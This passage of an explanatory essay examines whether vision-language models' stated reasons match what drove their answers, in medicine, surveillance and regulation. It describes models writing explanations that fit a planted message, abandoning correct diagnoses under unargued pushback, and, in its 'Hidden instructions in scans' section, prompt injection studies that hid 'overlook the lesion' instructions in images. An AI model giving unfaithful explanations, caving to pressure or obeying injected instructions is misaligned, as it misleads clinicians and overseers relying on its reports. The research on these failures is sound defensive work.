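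Both models followed the edit most often when it appeared as their own output. Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that the models use their stated reasoning in most of these cases. The results do show that the words affect the answer, but many of the edits left little to reason about. More than half of LLaVA-Med's cases concerned whether something was present. If the question is whether there is a fracture and the edited text says there is none, the model only has to repeat the text. LLaVA-Med followed 86.0% of the edits about presence but only 17.2% of those that switched left and right, compared with 74.3% and 47.4% for MedGemma. There were only 29 left-right cases for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, but a mistake about the side can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong one.

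The image stayed the same, so a model that followed the edit usually contradicted what it had first reported seeing. A shortcut could also affect the answer through the reasoning, as unmentioned hints did in text-only tests. If the letter in the corner led a model to write "there is an opacity in the left lung", and that sentence led it to answer "pneumonia", the model would pass the test without mentioning the letter. Bhowal and Mahanta did not check the reasoning against the images in this study.

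### Hidden instructions in scans

An attacker can also plant a cue on purpose by hiding an instruction in the material that a model receives, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four models of the time, using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The 594 attacks placed an instruction to overlook the lesion in the prompt or in an image. The models missed 17% to 41% of the lesions without an attack, depending on the model, and 57% to 92% with one.

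Attacks using text that people would be unlikely to notice worked about as well as attacks using obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, though faint text worked less well on the two Claude models. Asking a second copy of the model to look for malicious content did not reliably help. A prompt that stressed ethical behaviour reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not protect the other three models.

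Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, found similar effects in 100 short video clips of operations and colonoscopies. They added a false status message to the picture, suggesting that another system had already checked it. When the message stayed on screen throughout, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% and o4-mini's from 65% to 24%.

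They also asked the models to assess four signs of bleeding before giving a verdict: the fluid's colour, flow, source and quantity. Without the message, Gemini 1.5 Pro got all four signs right in every clip of visible bleeding. With a message that there was no bleeding, it got each sign right in only 70% to 87% of cases, and the verdict in 70%. o4-mini's accuracy on both the flow and the verdict fell from 73% to 37%. A surgeon who read these explanations could have found a false verdict supported by matching false findings, with no contradiction to reveal the error.

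Because the errors appeared before the verdict, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the message disrupted how the models perceived the video. But a model that had already accepted the message could also have written findings to fit it. The order of the text doesn't show which explanation is right, and in either case the findings would not alert the surgeon.

Neither study measured how often a model disclosed the planted text. Clusmann and colleagues counted missed lesions, and Zhang and colleagues scored whether the answers were correct. The surgical study does mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which resisted the attacks best, occasionally warned that a watermark did not match the video. Such a warning would be very useful to a surgeon, so future tests should record how often it appears in both successful and failed attacks.

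### What a clinician can check

A clinician can use a model's fluent account of its findings as a list of things to look for. If the model reports a mass in the right lung and the clinician can see it, the mass is evidence for the diagnosis regardless of how the model reached its answer. If there is no mass, the explanation is wrong, but Jin and colleagues' results show that the diagnosis may still be right. What caused the model's answer matters most when the clinician can't verify the finding, or when a hospital has to decide whether to trust the model with thousands of future patients.

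It is less clear how well clinicians catch wrong explanations in practice. Jin and colleagues' physicians could see the official answers when they rated the model's reasoning, which makes errors easier to find. Across the nine specialties, the physicians who had answered more questions correctly also tended to identify more flaws (rank correlation 0.92). This suggests that explanations may protect experts better than they protect less experienced doctors, who need more help, although differences between the specialties' cases could have contributed to the correlation. Heat maps would not necessarily solve this problem, since every VLM in *Attention Without Grounding* failed at least one test of whether its maps showed the relevant evidence.

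Repeating the question without the image is an easy check, but the result can make a model seem to rely on the image more or less than it does. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tried this on open models with yes-no questions about chest X-rays. Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same answer as before in 64.3% of the cases it had got right. This means that it could have reached those answers without the image, but other tests showed that it did use X-rays when it had them. Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any question about whether a finding was present, which only means that it detected that the image was missing.

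Replacing the X-ray with another patient's is more informative. Lotfinia and colleagues used one replacement with the same finding status as the original and one with the opposite status. A model that read every X-ray correctly would never change its answer in the first case and always change it in the second. The table shows how often correct answers changed, including when the researchers blacked out part of the original:

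| Change to the X-ray | Gemma-4-26B (%) | Qwen3-VL-32B (%) | MedGemma-1.5-4B (%) | LLaVA-Med-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient, same status | 22.3 | 25.7 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| Another patient, opposite status | 53.6 | 48.4 | 53.5 | 0.0 |
| Region with the finding blacked out | 29.8 | 17.5 | 33.5 | 0.0 |
| Similar-sized region elsewhere blacked out | 9.6 | 13.5 | 15.3 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B said "yes" to everything, which a hospital would discover after a few swaps. The other three models used the X-rays, but imperfectly.

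For a single patient, the most natural check is for the clinician to black out the region that the model cited. The result is hard to interpret without a second mask over an unrelated area, because Qwen3-VL-32B changed its answer almost as often when an unrelated area was covered. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because in 176 of the 452 masked cases at least one other region that radiologists had marked for the same finding remained visible. Masks and swaps are therefore more useful to a hospital testing a model on hundreds of images before adopting it than to a doctor with one patient.

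A model's confidence cannot replace these tests, because in the same study the models that used the X-rays were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region. A simpler safeguard is for the clinician to read the image first. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

Asking a VLM whether it is sure can make its answers worse. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested a leading VLM on 60 questions from the Italian state examination for physicians, each with either its real image or a blank one. The researchers then asked the model to reconsider, without offering any argument. It changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one, so keeping an answer was not a sign that it had used the image. When the researchers claimed that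 three specialists disagreed, it changed 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. On the 38 questions that it had previously answered correctly with or without the image, 99 of the 100 changes that remained after ten challenges replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Nearly all the starting answers were right, so few changes could have corrected an error, but a clinician who used this check would still have lost many correct diagnoses.

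The model's comments about the image were more useful. In 35 of the 60 cases, the response included a comment that the blank image was missing or unusable, but 29 of those responses still gave a confident answer. A clinician who read the whole response, and not just the diagnosis, would have had good reason to disregard those 29 answers.

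## Surveillance images

A doctor who doubts a model's explanation can go back to the scan. Security staff may have thousands of cameras to watch, so they often see only the clips a system selects and what it writes about them. They may also have only minutes to decide whether to call the police.

### Searches, alerts and summaries

The chipmaker NVIDIA offers software that applies VLMs to camera footage. NVIDIA says the software can search live and stored video for actions, events or attributes described in ordinary language, raise alerts in real time, check alerts from other detectors, and summarise hour-long videos.

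According to its documentation, NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Microservice* uses a VLM to check possible events, such as collisions, reported by a separate video analysis program. The service fetches the clip and sends it to the VLM with a prompt for that kind of event. The VLM writes a reasoning trace and then a verdict, and the service stores both with the alert. If an error interrupts the check, the service marks the alert "unverified". This safeguard is useful because VLMs have invented licence plates when no image was attached.

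In the sample response, the verdict is "confirmed" and the reasoning begins "The video shows vehicle 958750871 approaching the intersection". The number is a tracking ID from the original alert. The service doesn't draw boxes on the video by default, so a model would presumably get the number from the prompt, although the sentence presents it as something in the video.

After confirming an alert, the service can also call the VLM again for a fuller description. The sample prompt asks for the estimated speeds and visible damage in "this collision event". If the verdict was wrong, a model that follows this prompt will describe a collision that never happened.

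NVIDIA's *Alerting Service* includes a longer prompt for warehouses. The VLM has to decide whether a forklift would have hit a pedestrian, or come very close, if the pedestrian had stood still. It must also describe the video in a way that supports its verdict, and change the verdict if the two conflict. Because the prompt requires the description and verdict to agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the described events led to the verdict. The output format also puts the verdict before the description, so the description is a post hoc explanation unless the model has already worked through the scene in a reasoning trace.

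Police in the United States search footage for people by description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports at least hundreds of such searches on cameras from the company Flock, including "person on skateboard". Some searches named the target's race. *Wired* reporters later reconstructed part of Flock's software. According to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, the software now blocks some search terms related to race, ethnicity and religion. It also has a watch list that monitors part of a city until someone fits a description such as "person wearing scrubs".

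TechRadar does not mention written reasons for matches. An officer can see whether the person is wearing scrubs, but can't tell whether the system responded to the scrubs or to a hospital entrance in the background. This would matter most in unclear footage, where the officer can't easily check the clothes.

### Explained video anomaly detection

Video anomaly detectors score each part of a video by how unusual it is. Many recent systems add a VLM that describes the event. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) points out that these systems usually produce the score and the description in separate branches. The score doesn't depend on the description, so the description can't have caused the alert.

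Holmes-VAU produces both an anomaly score and a description of a video. When it was told to ignore a certain person in a video of a robbery, the description changed but the score stayed nearly the same. The new description even mentioned that person. This shows that the score doesn't depend on the description, but the original description could still have been accurate, because the same robbery could have produced both. To test whether it did, an experimenter would have to change the video instead of the prompt.

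D'Amicantonio and Bondarev come closer to this in their main experiment, which tests the detectors and not their verbal explanations. The detectors work on features, which are numbers that another network computes from the video. The method changes these features in four steps:

1. A VLM lists the people or objects in each training video, their actions and the outcomes.
2. A second model learns to predict this list from the video's features.
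3. A generator rebuilds the features of a test video, either with the full list or with part of it removed.
4. The researchers compare the detector's performance on the two versions.

If Φ is the detector's performance over the whole dataset, the effect of removing part m is

Δₘ = Φ(rebuilt with the full list) − Φ(rebuilt without m)

On one set of crime videos, removing everything that led to an outcome lowered the AUROC of six detectors by 4.23 to 6.78 points out of 100. Removing the same number of random items altered the features about as much overall, but its effect on AUROC ranged from a rise of 1.45 points to a drop of 1.13. The detectors therefore seem to respond to which content is missing, not just to how much the features change.

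The result depends on the researchers having trained the second model to treat the removal of outcomes as a large change and the removal of background events as a small one. Without this training, removing outcomes had no more effect than removing random items. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev also say that their method can't measure reliance on the background. This is a serious gap, because they cite earlier work by Liu and Ma in which detectors used the background as a cue for the anomaly. A detector could flag footage of a shop because robberies often happen in shops, while the attached description correctly mentions a man reaching over the counter. The method also measures a detector's behaviour over a whole dataset, so it can't check the explanation of a single alert.

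Other systems use the text as an input to the decision. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents a detector that describes what people and objects are doing, then compares these descriptions with descriptions of normal activity. An unusual description therefore helps cause the alert. But the model may have written "running" because of a dark street or a person's clothes, and the comparison can't reveal this.

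*LATERN* (Piehl and Ye, 2026) uses a VLM to score parts of a video, combines the scores into events, and explains each event. Piehl and Ye report gains in detection accuracy and "explanation consistency". Consistent explanations may be easier for an operator to use, but their consistency doesn't show what produced the scores. No study of video anomaly detection seems to have removed the behaviour cited in an explanation from the video and checked whether the alert disappeared.

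### Changing only the person's appearance

Researchers have edited pictures to study a different problem, whether a VLM judges people differently because of how they look. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), by Phillip Howard and colleagues, tested five open models and one commercial model on sets of images that differed in a person's social attributes, such as race or gender. Because the rest of the image stayed similar, the researchers could trace differences in the output to those attributes. They measured toxicity, stereotypes, words about competence and numerical ratings. Most of the text was harmless, but the models occasionally produced highly offensive descriptions.

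*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) controls the comparison more tightly by changing only the face in a real photograph. The model receives two versions and chooses, for example, which person it would feel more comfortable asking for directions. The prompt instructs the model to approximate how people in society might judge, even if this reflects stereotypes. Its choice may therefore reflect its estimate of other people's prejudices rather than how it would judge someone in a security system. The prompt also forbids any explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the model would report that the face determined its choice.

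*Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) compares ten skin-tone groups by the probability that a model answers "yes" to questions such as whether a person is polite. This comparison can detect differences too small to change the answer. In an alert system, such a difference could still matter if the score was close to the threshold.

*FairLens* (2026) asks models whether a person appears suspicious or looks like a threat, and requests a one-sentence explanation. Other questions ask why someone might mistakenly see the person as threatening. A model can invent an answer to that for almost anyone, so the answer may reveal nothing about the model's own judgment.

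No published experiment seems to have changed only a person's apparent sex, skin tone or clothing, recorded a change in a VLM's judgment and then checked whether the VLM's explanation mentioned the altered feature. There is some reason to expect explanations to omit it, since in a different task, judging hair colour, VLMs that may have used gender almost never gave it as a reason.

The two kinds of test would be easy to combine. Suppose a model calls a man suspicious and gives as its reason that his hands are in his pockets. An experimenter then edits only his skin tone, and the model calls him relaxed. His hands may have contributed to the first judgment, but they can't explain why the second was different. The experimenter could collect many such pairs and count how often the model's explanation mentions skin tone. Repeating each question with the unedited picture would show how often the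 judgment changes by chance.

### A snack bag and a false gun alert

On 20 October 2025, an AI system flagged a possible gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police drew their guns on a student who had been holding a bag of crisps. The system, made by Omnilert, is a weapon detector that sends images to staff for review, not a VLM that explains its own answers, and people supplied the reasons for the alert afterwards.

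Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The principal did not know about the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that, on a phone, zooming in on the student's hand could make a user overlook the cancellation message.

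The two explanations of the false alert differ. Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* reports that an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the bag's colours and the way the student held it. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand, and said the system had not detected the bag as a threat. The student's account, reported by ABC 17 News, partly fits both. He said he had been holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out".

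Both explanations are plausible, and both involve how the student held the bag. Neither account, as reported, includes a test that changed the image. Someone could edit the footage to paint over the bag, separately edit it to change the hand's position, and run the detector on each version. The results would affect how to fix the detector, because training on more pictures of shiny packaging might not help if the hand was the cause.

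A written reason would probably have made little difference to the staff who cancelled the alert, since the image was enough for them, but it could have mattered more to the principal and the police. An accurate reason, such as "a small object extends beyond the fingers", would have suggested how weak the evidence was, while a false one, such as "the grip of a handgun is visible", could have made the report more alarming. The officers responded to "a suspicious person with a weapon", so the report had already lost the uncertainty of the original alert. A false but confident sentence is easy to repeat over the phone to someone who can't check it against the image.

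The reason also matters to the student, who is Black. His grandfather believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias and said the software analyzes moving objects without regard to race or gender. However, a detector can misjudge some people more often because of their appearance, even if its designers never gave it race as a category. Changing the person's appearance in the same footage, or comparing false alerts between groups, would provide better evidence than a description of what the software is meant to detect.

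### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act wouldn't apply to a school in Maryland, but it does set rules for some similar systems in Europe. It puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in its Annex III. Four articles bear most directly on explanations and human oversight:

- Article 13 requires providers to give the organisations that use a system enough information to interpret its output.
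- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it.
- Article 26 requires the organisations that use a system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

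These rules cover only some camera alerts. Annex III includes remote biometric identification, emotion recognition, monitoring workers' behaviour and several police uses, such as assessing whether evidence is reliable. A VLM that detects guns, collisions or people in scrubs may not fit any of these categories.

Most of the duties also don't apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the compliance date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it is less clear whether anyone can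 rely on it now.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned police, with exceptions, from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other biometric data. Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. None of these bans requires a vision-language model's explanation of an alert to be faithful.

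Even when the postponed duties apply, an organisation might appear to meet them with an unfaithful explanation. Article 86 requires the explanation to be clear and meaningful, which a false account arguably isn't. But it doesn't prescribe a test such as changing the image, and a regulator who reads only the explanation can't detect the problem. An organisation might also describe the system's role correctly ("the system flagged the video and an employee confirmed it") without saying which features of the image led to the alert.

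Suppose a VLM flags a man outside a shop because he is wearing a hood, but writes that he "repeatedly looked at the cameras". An employee watches the clip, sees him look up twice and confirms the alert. The record now looks sound, with a specific reason and a human decision, but the employee has checked only that the man looked at the cameras, not whether this caused the alert. Written explanations can also increase unearned trust. In Sieker and colleagues' experiment, participants gave a system that received only greyscale images more credit for recognising colours when it explained its answers.

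If the man asks for an explanation, he will be told that he looked at the cameras. He can't truthfully deny it, and he has no reason to bring up the hood. The shop could discover the problem by running the same clip with the hood edited out, or by checking whether people in hoods account for an unusually large share of its false alerts.
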